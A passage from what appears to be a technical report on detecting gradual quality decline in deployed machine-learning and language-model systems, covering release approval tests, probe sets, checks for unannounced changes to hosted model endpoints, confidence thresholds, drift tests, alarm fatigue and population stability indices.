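Drug researchers call this accumulation bio-creep, which can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical classifiers in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They judged each model on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. The simulated manufacturer alternated between the measures, proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one and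 1.25 points better on the other, so both gradually fell.

Both measures started near 79%. They ended at about 72% when the approval test used the last approved model as its reference, and at about 78% when it used the initial model.

The launch model is a poor reference once later models have become much better, because an update can beat it and still be much worse than the current model. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Both measures began near 70%. The policy that compared updates with the launch model approved dozens, many of them bad, and ended at 75%. The policy that compared them with the last approved model ended at 80%.

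Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every model approved so far, under a limit on the expected number of bad approvals. The limit matters because each test might pass a bad update, and the risk grows with the number of tests. This policy did well in both simulations, ending at about 78% in the first and 80% in the second. It failed in another simulation, where the ranking of the models changed over time. There it approved updates that looked better only temporarily and ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a manufacturer that never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* points out that the earlier guarantees hold only while the data distribution stays constant.

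Grading answers is most of the work in such comparisons, but much of it is unnecessary. When two releases give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their error rates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases a release test on this fact. Two models' error rates can differ by at most the share of requests on which they disagree, so the developer can show without any grading that an update that changes fewer than 1% of answers is at most 1 percentage point worse. When more answers change, graders check only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. Updates that did need grading took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when graders checked requests at random.

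The method makes each comparison more reliable, but small losses can still add up when each release is compared only with its predecessor. Even if ten tests in a row correctly show that a release is less than 1 point worse than the one before it, the total loss could be almost 10 points. A developer could run the same test against a preserved older release, but this would take more labels because older releases usually disagree more with the candidate. The number of labels needed grows roughly with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerated loss, so a rise in disagreement from 5% to 15% requires about nine times as many labels.

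The identity also requires a score that depends only on the answer and the correct label. The identity applies to classification, but Balachandran excludes open-ended text graded by a judge.

### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed set of test inputs that the operator runs repeatedly through the production system. Because the inputs never change, a lasting change in the score has to come from the model, its software or settings, or the grading. With an audit sample, the operator can't separate these causes from a change in what users ask.

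The same property prevents a probe set from detecting changes in users' inputs. In the earlier message-classifier example, a growing share of complaints raises the error from 8% to 10%, but a probe set with the original mix still shows 8%. The probe score is therefore most useful alongside the audit error. If the audit error rises and the probe score stays flat, the inputs or their correct answers have probably changed. If both get worse, the operator should first examine recent changes to the model and software.

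Probes also have to follow the same path as users' requests. In Anthropic's 2026 incident, probes sent through the API would not have detected the faults, which were in Claude Code. Single-question probes sent through Claude Code would still have missed the caching bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The 2025 compiler bug depended on batch size, so a test on a lightly loaded server might have missed it too.

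The required size of a probe set depends on how often individual results change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compares two versions of a model on the same questions and counts the flips, which are questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. It then applies a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a loss, so the test checks whether losses make up significantly more than half of the flips.

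If p is the share of questions that flip and δ is the drop in accuracy, their formula for the test's power gives the required number of questions as

N ≈ p (z_α + z_β)² / δ²,

where z_α and z_β are values from the normal distribution set by the accepted rates of false alarms and missed drops. For a 1-point drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the formula gives these sizes:

| Share of questions that flip | Questions for an 80% chance of detection | Questions for a 95% chance |
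|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 10,800 |

At the example model's 8% error rate, two separate random samples would each need about 9,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop. Using the same questions both times removes much of the noise, because hard questions tend to stay hard. But detecting a half-point drop still takes four times as many questions as detecting a one-point drop. A 5% chance of a false alarm is also too high for daily use, since a daily check would then raise one about every 20 days. With the 3σ limit from the running example, a probe set with 5% flips would need about 7,400 questions rather than 3,100.

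Some results flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the run and varied the serving software and hardware in ways that should not affect quality. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped, because small rounding errors can change which token the model picks. None of these variants failed the test.

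The test did detect real losses. Storing some intermediate results at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points, and a drop that large would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tests. The smallest loss the team highlights, 0.3 points on a larger Llama model, is less certain. Its p-value was 0.025 with all tasks pooled, but the team tested 17 variants, so one such result could easily occur by chance.

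An operator can save effort by removing benchmark questions that almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a 12,032-question benchmark ten times with some randomness in the answers, and found 5,604 questions whose results never changed. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that appeared when they tested two degraded versions of the model. But the shorter benchmark no longer measures overall accuracy, and it could miss a new fault that affects only questions the model used to answer reliably.

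### Tests for unannounced changes in hosted models

A company that rents a model usually cannot see when the supplier changes it, but it can test for changes by regularly sending the same prompts to the endpoint, the address where the supplier serves the model. Researchers have recently made such tests much cheaper by checking only whether the outputs have changed, which requires no correct answers.

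*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model by sending it the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. Some suppliers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several replies and tests whether the averages have changed. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling altered models from unaltered ones. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.88, and the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. The single-letter method is clearly cheaper, however. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

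The team then checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The changes remain unconfirmed because the suppliers the team contacted either did not reply or declined to give details. The live detector was designed for sudden changes. It compared the last 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them and flagged only jumps far above the endpoint's usual variation. It could therefore miss a change spread over several months, because adjacent days would look almost identical.

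Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the tied tokens. A tiny change in its weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the replies. The method records 50 replies per prompt at the start and later compares three new replies to each of five prompts with them. It detected models altered by a single step of further training with an AUROC of 0.87.

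In a 23-day trial, eight of the 53 endpoints checked daily showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the supplier Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The test can detect very small changes but gives little information about their size, because a small update and a complete replacement can both break the same tie.

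Repeated checks can also reveal differences too small for a single check to detect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor. It converts 800 short replies to a fixed set of prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how far these have moved from a stored baseline, and adds up the evidence from successive checks until it passes a limit. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 hourly checks to detect a reduction in temperature, which controls how random the replies are, from 0.7 to 0.6. The evidence accumulated over those checks because the baseline stayed the same.

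In live use, Stability Monitor raised an alarm that one supplier confirmed had coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. It raised an alarm at almost every check of another supplier's endpoint, but detected no changes in the same model when the model's own developer served it. After each alarm, Stability Monitor adopts the latest replies as its new baseline. Like a release gate that compares each version only with the previous one, it therefore records every detected change but does not measure the total change from the original model.

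Faults that affect a small share of requests are harder to find. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures how the chance of detection depends on the share of replies that come from a lower-precision copy of the model. *You've Changed* (2025) uses statistics of the generated text and can detect when the proportions change in a mixture of replies from two models. Both methods need a sample large enough to include altered replies. The 15 requests of one border-input check would have an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request at the 0.8% share of August 2025, and a 93% chance at the 16% peak.

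A detected change may also be harmless. In the Amazon experiments, one lower-precision version of Llama flipped 8.7% of the results with no measurable loss of accuracy. Customers still have to grade outputs on their own tasks to learn whether a change matters. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend that customers write down the behavior they require, group their tests by type of risk and set a separate limit for each group. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across models, but tasks that required strictly formatted data often broke, a loss that an overall score could have hidden. One database function passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five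 times, so randomness could also explain the failure.

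## Why does checking each output against a threshold not reveal the decline?

Many deployed systems score each output before it reaches the user, and block it or send it to a human reviewer if the score is below a cut-off. These per-output checks can stop individual bad answers, but they are a poor way to detect that bad answers are becoming more common.

Some checks use the model's confidence. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) lists five measures of it for multiple-choice questions: the probability of the top answer, its lead over the runner-up, the entropy (spread) of the probabilities, the agreement between repeated attempts, and the certainty the model states when asked. Other checks use an outlier score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. They are meant to detect and reject unusual inputs because neural networks tend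 to do worse on them, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). A third kind of check uses a quality grader, often a language model, to score the finished answer.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, write a check of this kind as a rule that rejects input x when

s(x) ≤ γ,

where s is the score and γ is the cut-off. The rule takes one input at a time, so the day's other scores have no effect on the result. They consider it suitable for finding anomalies but not for detecting distribution shift.

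### What a cut-off leaves out

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the operator sets the cut-off 3σ below the launch mean. At launch, 0.135% of outputs fall below it. If the mean then drops by 0.25σ, the cut-off is only 2.75σ below the new mean, and the share rises to 0.30%. At 10,000 outputs a day, the number of flags rises from about 14 a day to about 30. Staff handle each flag as a separate case, and no single case shows that the daily number has risen.

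Averaging the same 10,000 scores gives much stronger evidence of the drop. Their mean has a standard error of σ/√10,000, or 0.01σ, so the drop of 0.25σ is 25 standard errors. Single scores barely show it, because a random score from after the drop is lower than one from before it only 57% of the time.

If the drop were spread evenly over a year, the daily number of flags would rise by about one every three weeks. The expected mean score would be three standard errors below its launch value after 44 days, but the expected number of flags would take about 272 days to rise three standard deviations above its own, because a count of flags shows only whether each score is past the cut-off. These figures assume independent scores and no ordinary variation between days, so a real chart would need wider limits and would reveal the decline later.

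In the running example, suppose the model produces 10,000 outputs a day and a check flags 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. At launch, the check flags 424 outputs a day and lets 560 wrong ones through. After a year, when the error rate has reached 15.3%, it flags 628 and lets 1,071 wrong ones through. It still catches 30% of the errors, as designed, but users receive nearly twice as many wrong answers.

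### Errors that look like correct answers

The number of flags rises in that example only because the new errors get low scores as often as the old ones did. If the check flags the new errors as rarely as it flags correct answers, the number of flags doesn't change.

| Day | Wrong outputs produced | Flags if new errors score like old errors | Flags if new errors score like correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
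| 0 | 800 | 424 | 424 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 480 | 424 |
| 365 | 1,530 | 628 | 424 |

The case in the last column can occur when the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y|X), changes but the distribution of inputs does not. A frozen model's confidence depends only on its weights and the input, so the distribution of its scores stays the same no matter how many answers have become wrong.

Checking each output against a threshold can miss many outdated facts. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six language models questions such as who leads a government or coaches a team. Some of the correct answers had changed since the end of the models' training data. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency performed near chance at identifying the changed facts, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, where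 0.5 is chance. The models often named a previous holder of the post. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of these outdated answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

A check designed to find outdated facts did much better. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize changed facts from the models' internal activations, and it reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. Even a formula based only on how often a post's holder had changed reached 0.71 on facts with a recorded earlier change. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the much larger models in commercial use.

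Confidence can also become less informative when the questions change. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports that on much harder biomedical questions, confidence was almost unrelated to whether an answer was right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several kinds of task. On logic problems, Sonnet's gap grew from 34 percentage points before it worked out its answer to 47 points afterwards, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both models had smaller gaps on trivia questions. A cut-off chosen for trivia could therefore let through many more errors if users began sending logic problems.

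Model updates cause a related problem. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* that methods for estimating confidence did poorly on questions that one saved version of a model answered correctly and another answered incorrectly, even when the methods were well calibrated on the full dataset. Operators also have little published information about calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys technical reports on major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and finds no calibration metrics in any.

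A separate grader may not solve the problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic judges of factual accuracy may introduce correlated errors. For example, a grader whose training data are as old as the model's could accept the same outdated name.

Researchers noticed the weakness of confidence scores well before current language models. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues with showing that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. More recent work on images shows that the effect depends on the kind of change. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to recognize broad categories and then tested them on new subtypes, such as unfamiliar species from a known order. Accuracy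 fell by 29 to 40 points on four of the five benchmarks and by 7 to 13 on the other, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all five.

Su and colleagues also degraded familiar images with noise, blur and other corruptions until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images, compared with 9.9 on the new subtypes. A confidence check is therefore better at detecting corrupted images than new subtypes.

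The average confidence did fall, however, and an operator could chart it. On one benchmark, a standard image model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, and its average confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3%. If new subtypes gradually grew to 24% of the traffic, the model's error would rise by 7.3 points, as in the running example, while its average confidence would fall by 2.7 points. An operator could easily detect that drop across thousands of images, but would greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy from it.

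Rescaling the confidence scores on familiar data reduced the overconfidence on new subtypes but didn't remove it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports only a partial correction for a language model.

### Outlier detection and tests on batches

Outlier scores are meant to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but many of them use the monitored model's own confidence or internal features, so they can miss unfamiliar inputs. *Position*, a critique of such methods, points out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane. In experiments by Su and colleagues, a confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 6% to 16% of images of new subtypes. A score based on distance from the familiar categories did slightly worse than chance, though it improved when the model had first trained on a broader set of images.

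The inputs can also shift without any single input being unusual. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this by running ODIN, an outlier detector, on images of handwritten digits. They set its cut-off to flag 5% of normal images. When the classifier had never seen a 5 in training, ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. When the classifier had trained on all ten digits and the new data consisted entirely of 5s, ODIN flagged only 4%, because each 5 was an ordinary digit.

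A batch test looks for this kind of change by comparing a group of recent inputs with a reference group. It can use the same score as a per-output check. Dadalto and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

KS = sup_δ |F₂(δ) − F₁(δ)|,

where F₁(δ) and F₂(δ) are the shares of reference and recent scores at or below δ. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value, so it uses the whole distribution instead of one cut-off.

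Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared scores for single images with tests on batches under the same shift. They trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six single-image scores had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, and cut-offs with a true-positive rate of 95% had false-positive rates of 83% to 88%. Tests on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images generally improved as the batches grew. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images, while others required larger batches.

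Small batches can be enough to detect a shift because averaging reduces noise. The confidence score in this experiment had an AUROC of 0.724, which two normal distributions of equal width would give if their means were 0.84σ apart. Single scores would then overlap heavily, but the mean of 16 scores has a standard error of σ/4, so the batch mean moves by about 3.4 standard errors. The shift was also large and sudden, since the two collections differ in several ways at once. Detecting slow drift would need larger batches, especially near the start.

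A study of medical images gives a better idea of how many samples are needed to detect subtler shifts. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For each simulated shift, they trained a second classifier to tell reference images from new ones. If it separates them better than chance on held-out images, the two groups probably differ. The table shows how often the test detected each shift when the second classifier had 1,000 training images, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

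| New images come only from | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest acceptable quality level | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients of one sex | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The first two shifts lowered the grading model's accuracy from 87% to 84%. The test could not detect the change in the patients' sex ratio at these sizes, but with 30,000 training images, it detected that change 79% of the time in batches of 500.

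### Monitoring flags and scores over time

The simplest fix is to keep the per-output check and chart its results. The operator records the share of outputs flagged each day, along with the mean or full distribution of the scores, and looks for a lasting change from a reference. In the running example, if new errors score like old ones, the expected number of flags rises three standard deviations above its launch level after about 108 days.

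*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a language-model system that calculates confidence and outlier scores for every decision, then runs three detectors on the stream of decisions. One detector compares the frequencies of predicted labels in a window of 50 decisions with reference frequencies. The developers set the alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift would raise a false alarm.

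In an older IBM experiment, *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) tested such monitoring on gradual change. They slowly added images of an unfamiliar digit to a classifier's inputs and tracked only its confidence. Their sequential tests missed few of the changes, though gradual ones took longest to detect. Ordinary tests repeated on each batch raised far too many false alarms. They used outlier detection only after an alarm, to pick up to ten suspicious images for a person to inspect. In many trials, at least 60% of these images showed the new digit. The classifier was more confident about some of the unfamiliar images than about normal ones, so a check for low confidence would have passed them.

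Charting the scores still misses some harmful shifts. In the experiment with only 5s, the flag rate would have fallen from 5% to 4%, which an operator might have taken as an improvement. Testing the whole distribution of the model's outputs can also fail. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), Koch, Schürch and colleagues validated a digit classifier on a mixture of intact and partly covered digits, then gave it only partly covered ones. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.9%. A separately trained classifier reliably detected the shift with 100 images, but a test on the digit classifier's own outputs rarely detected it even with 500.

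A change in the scores can also be harmless, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* concludes that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they matter. Only two of the sources it reviews monitor changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. When that relationship changes but the inputs don't, the scores contain no evidence of the decline, and methods that estimate accuracy from confidence will miss it too. The operator then needs outside evidence, such as an audit sample, that the old answers are no longer correct.

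## What does a threshold fixed to launch performance catch, and what does it miss?

A fixed threshold stays in place while the model gets worse, so a steady decline must eventually cross it. In the running example, the true error reaches the 3σ limit, 11.64%, on day 182. Noise in the daily samples usually sets off the first alarm much earlier, but staff can't easily tell that alarm from a false one.

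### Alarms in the running example

The alarm sounds when at least 59 of the day's 500 graded outputs are wrong, so the chance of an alarm on day t is

a_t = P(X ≥ 59),

where X follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials and an error probability of 0.08 + 0.0002t. Multiplying the daily chances of no alarm, 1 − a_t, gives the chance that the monitor has stayed silent since launch.

| Day | True error | Chance of an alarm that day | Chance of at least one alarm so far |
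|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 13% |
| 61 | 9.2% | 3.1% | 51% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10% | 96% |
| 150 | 11.0% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 182 | 11.6% | 48% | over 99.9% |

The median first alarm comes on day 61, when the true error is 9.2%. About 80% of first alarms come between day 26 and day 90. That is soon enough for an operator who can tolerate an error of up to 10%, because there is a 96% chance of at least one alarm by the day the error reaches that level.

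But the alarm helps only if staff believe it. An engineer who waits for the next day's sample to confirm it will see a normal reading 97% of the time, even if the model is declining. An alarm on day 61 is about 16 times as likely from the declining model as from a healthy one, but healthy models may be far more common. If one in 20 monitored models were declining at this rate and the rest were stable, slightly more than half of the alarms on day 61 would be false.

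If staff acted only after three alarms in a row, they would typically act around day 160, when the true error is 11.2% and has been above 10% for two months. A healthy model would produce three alarms in a row about once in 390,000 years, so this rule gives far more protection against false alarms than necessary.

Requiring several high readings works better with a lower limit. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) studies rules of this kind because three-sigma charts detect medium and large shifts quickly but are insensitive to small ones. In the example, an alarm after three consecutive days with at least 48 wrong outputs would typically sound around day 57, slightly sooner than the original alarm. A healthy model would also set it off less often, about once in 840 days instead of once in 520.

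Older readings add even more evidence. On day 61, the average error over the past 30 days is expected to be 8.9%, which is 4.2 standard errors above 8%. Much of the delay therefore comes from judging each day separately, and statistics that accumulate evidence across days can shorten it while keeping the same fixed reference.

A fixed reference also preserves any mistake in the original estimate. Suppose the developers estimated the launch error from 1,000 validation outputs, which gives a standard error of 0.86 points. If their estimate was one standard error too low, a healthy model would set off a false alarm about every 43 days. If it was one standard error too high, the limit would be 12.7%, and the declining model's true error wouldn't reach it until day 234. The formula for the limit matters much less. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* describes setting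 it either as a multiple of the standard error or from a chosen probability of a false alarm. In the example, the first method gives a limit of 59 wrong outputs, and the second gives 60 if the chosen probability is the normal curve's 0.135%.

### How launch performance becomes a poor reference

After a few years, a healthy model's error may differ from its error at launch. One reason is that the mix of users and requests changes. The message classifier described earlier gets 20% of complaints and 5% of other messages wrong. If complaints grow from a fifth of the traffic to 44%, its overall error reaches the 11.6% limit, even though it handles each kind of message as well as before. Users receive more wrong answers, but an engineer who searches the model and its software for a fault won't find one.

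A change in the opposite direction can hide a real decline. If complaints fall to a tenth of the traffic, the classifier's overall error should fall to 6.5%. Its error rates on both kinds of message could then each rise by 23% before the overall error returned to 8%, and by 79% before the overall error reached the limit.

The mix of messages sent to a popular service can change a lot. According to Harvard D3's summary of a study of ChatGPT use, non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% of all messages over the study period. If a model got 12% of work messages and 5% of other messages wrong, that change alone would lower its overall error rate from 8.3% to 6.9%.

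The task can also become harder because users attempt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest stretches of autonomous work in Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's explanations include more ambitious tasks, growing trust among experienced users and improvements to the product. An agent given harder tasks could fail more often even as it improved. But the figures cover only the longest 0.1% of turns, so they are weak evidence of how the typical task changed.

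Developers sometimes change the test. In interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), many engineers described adding live failures to their validation sets so that later versions wouldn't repeat them. This makes the test more useful, but its results can no longer be compared directly with those from launch. If a model gets 40 of 500 validation cases wrong and its developers add 25 past failures that it still can't handle, its measured error rises from 8% to 12.4%, which is above the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

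Launch performance also becomes a poor reference when a model improves, as in the release tests described earlier. Suppose an update cuts the example model's error to 5%, and the error then rises again by 0.02 percentage points a day. With the old limit, the first alarm would typically come about 210 days after the update, when the error was 9.2%. By then, users would be getting nearly twice as many wrong answers as just after the update.

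These problems matter less when the threshold is based on what users need. Some of the teams that Shankar and Garcia interviewed had service-level objectives, which are commitments to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for a system that classifies images. If accuracy falls below 95%, the system counts as broken, whatever the cause. Such an objective stays meaningful when the traffic changes, but an alarm set at 95% still misses a decline from 99% to 96%.

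### Alarm fatigue and muted alarms

One chart with a false alarm every 520 days is manageable, but a team with 100 such charts gets a false alarm about every five days. Many teams monitor every input and output of a model separately. Shankar and Garcia found that engineers who got too many false alarms grew tired of them and silenced some, and so risked missing real drops in performance. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one critical alert in years. Another reported that new staff "freak out in the first 2 rotations" of on-call duty, so they first shadow a colleague until they recognize the usual patterns.

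Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves instead of silencing them, since even a false alarm can contain information about the system. But when the engineer who set the limits leaves, others struggle to interpret them. One interviewee said that nobody knew what values to set, and that this was a harder problem than the alert software.

Some teams automate the filtering. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, describes an internal tool that tracks how often engineers acted on each type of alert. Its user gave the example of an alert that engineers had ignored 45% of the roughly 1,000 times it appeared. Such a filter could hide slow drift, because early alarms are isolated and engineers have probably dismissed many like them.

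Surveys also report the problem but don't measure it well. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and found that they rely heavily on thresholds. Only about a third answered an open question about the difficulties of monitoring. Of their answers, 40% concerned the extra work, including alert fatigue, and 31% concerned setup, including the choice of alert limits. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found complaints about alerts and thresholds in 15 of its 94 sources. It also counted 19 sources that address some part of the problem, but it still lists alert fatigue and the balance between sensitivity and false alarms as unsolved. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production.

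Widening the limit is less drastic than muting the alarm, but it still delays detection. If the example's operator moved the limit from 3σ to 4σ, an alarm would require 65 wrong outputs. A healthy model would then set it off about once in 32 years instead of once in 520 days. The declining model would typically set off its first alarm on day 112, when its true error is 10.2%, instead of day 61.

### False alarms in a simulated month

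A threshold can also be tied to the data that the model met at launch instead of its launch error. Banks often do this for credit scoring with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how customers are spread over groups, such as income bands, at two dates. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

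PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j),

where q_j is the share of the reference data in group j and P_j is the share of the recent data. The index is 0 when all the shares match. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and a higher value a substantial one.

The rule does not measure the effect on the model. When the share of complaints in the message example grows from a fifth to a third, the PSI for message type is 0.09. The rule would class this as no substantial change, although the classifier's error has risen from 8% to 10%.

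The rule also uses the same limit for any number of records. Smaller samples differ more from the reference by chance, so their PSI tends to be higher even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured this effect by simulating 30 days of monitoring with the 14-feature Adult Income dataset. Singh drew each day's records at random from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh calculated PSI over ten equally filled ranges and set the alarm limit at 0.2.

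The table compares PSI with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and with adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell recent records from reference ones. Each figure is the number of days out of 30 with a false alarm, averaged over five runs.

| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
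| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only above about 200 records, but that number probably doesn't apply to other datasets. For ten equally filled groups and a stable population, the number of records times the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom. With 100 records, one feature's PSI would then exceed 0.2 about 2% of the time, and at least one of 14 independent features would exceed it on about 22% of days. Singh observed false alarms on 97% of days. Rare categories may explain the difference, since du Pisanie and colleagues point out that PSI becomes infinite when a group appears in only one of the two datasets. An operator can instead simulate stable data of the right size and set the limit from the results, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe.

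Singh also tested how well the methods detect drift by gradually raising people's ages over ten days, with 200 records a day. When ages rose by 5 years in total, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the drifting days and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 30%. When they rose by 20 years, the rates were 84% and 90%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features at once, missed every shift with its default settings. A five-year rise in average age within ten days is very fast for a real population, so these detection rates don't carry over to drift that takes months.

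Singh's other main conclusion is that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. The detailed results support neither claim. They show the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction at every sample size, and include no detection rates with the correction. The stated cut-off of 0.007 is also wrong for 14 features, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Without the correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about half of all days, not on the reported 0.2 days out of 30. The software may have applied the correction in both cases.

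The trade-off that Singh describes is real, however, and the running example shows roughly how large it is. Suppose the operator charts 14 error rates, each from its own daily sample of 500, and wants no more false alarms in total than one chart would produce. The correction then raises each chart's limit from 59 wrong outputs to 65. This is the same as moving from 3σ to 4σ, so the typical first alarm comes 51 days later.

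### Slow drift in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, asked how slowly a robot's sensors must drift for a monitor with a fixed baseline to miss it. Hong trained an agent to control each of four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), then trained a separate neural network, the world model, to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the agent's action. The monitor tracked the squared error of these predictions.

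Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and supplied the baseline. Hong then added a growing offset to the robot's velocity readings, equal to

ε × t

after t steps of drift, where ε is the drift rate. There were 16 rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and 80 episodes for each combination of conditions.

Hong tried three families of detectors. The first smooths the prediction error and raises an alarm when the smoothed error stays several standard deviations above the baseline for a set number of steps. The second responds to a rise in the variance of the error, and the third to errors above a high percentile of the baseline.

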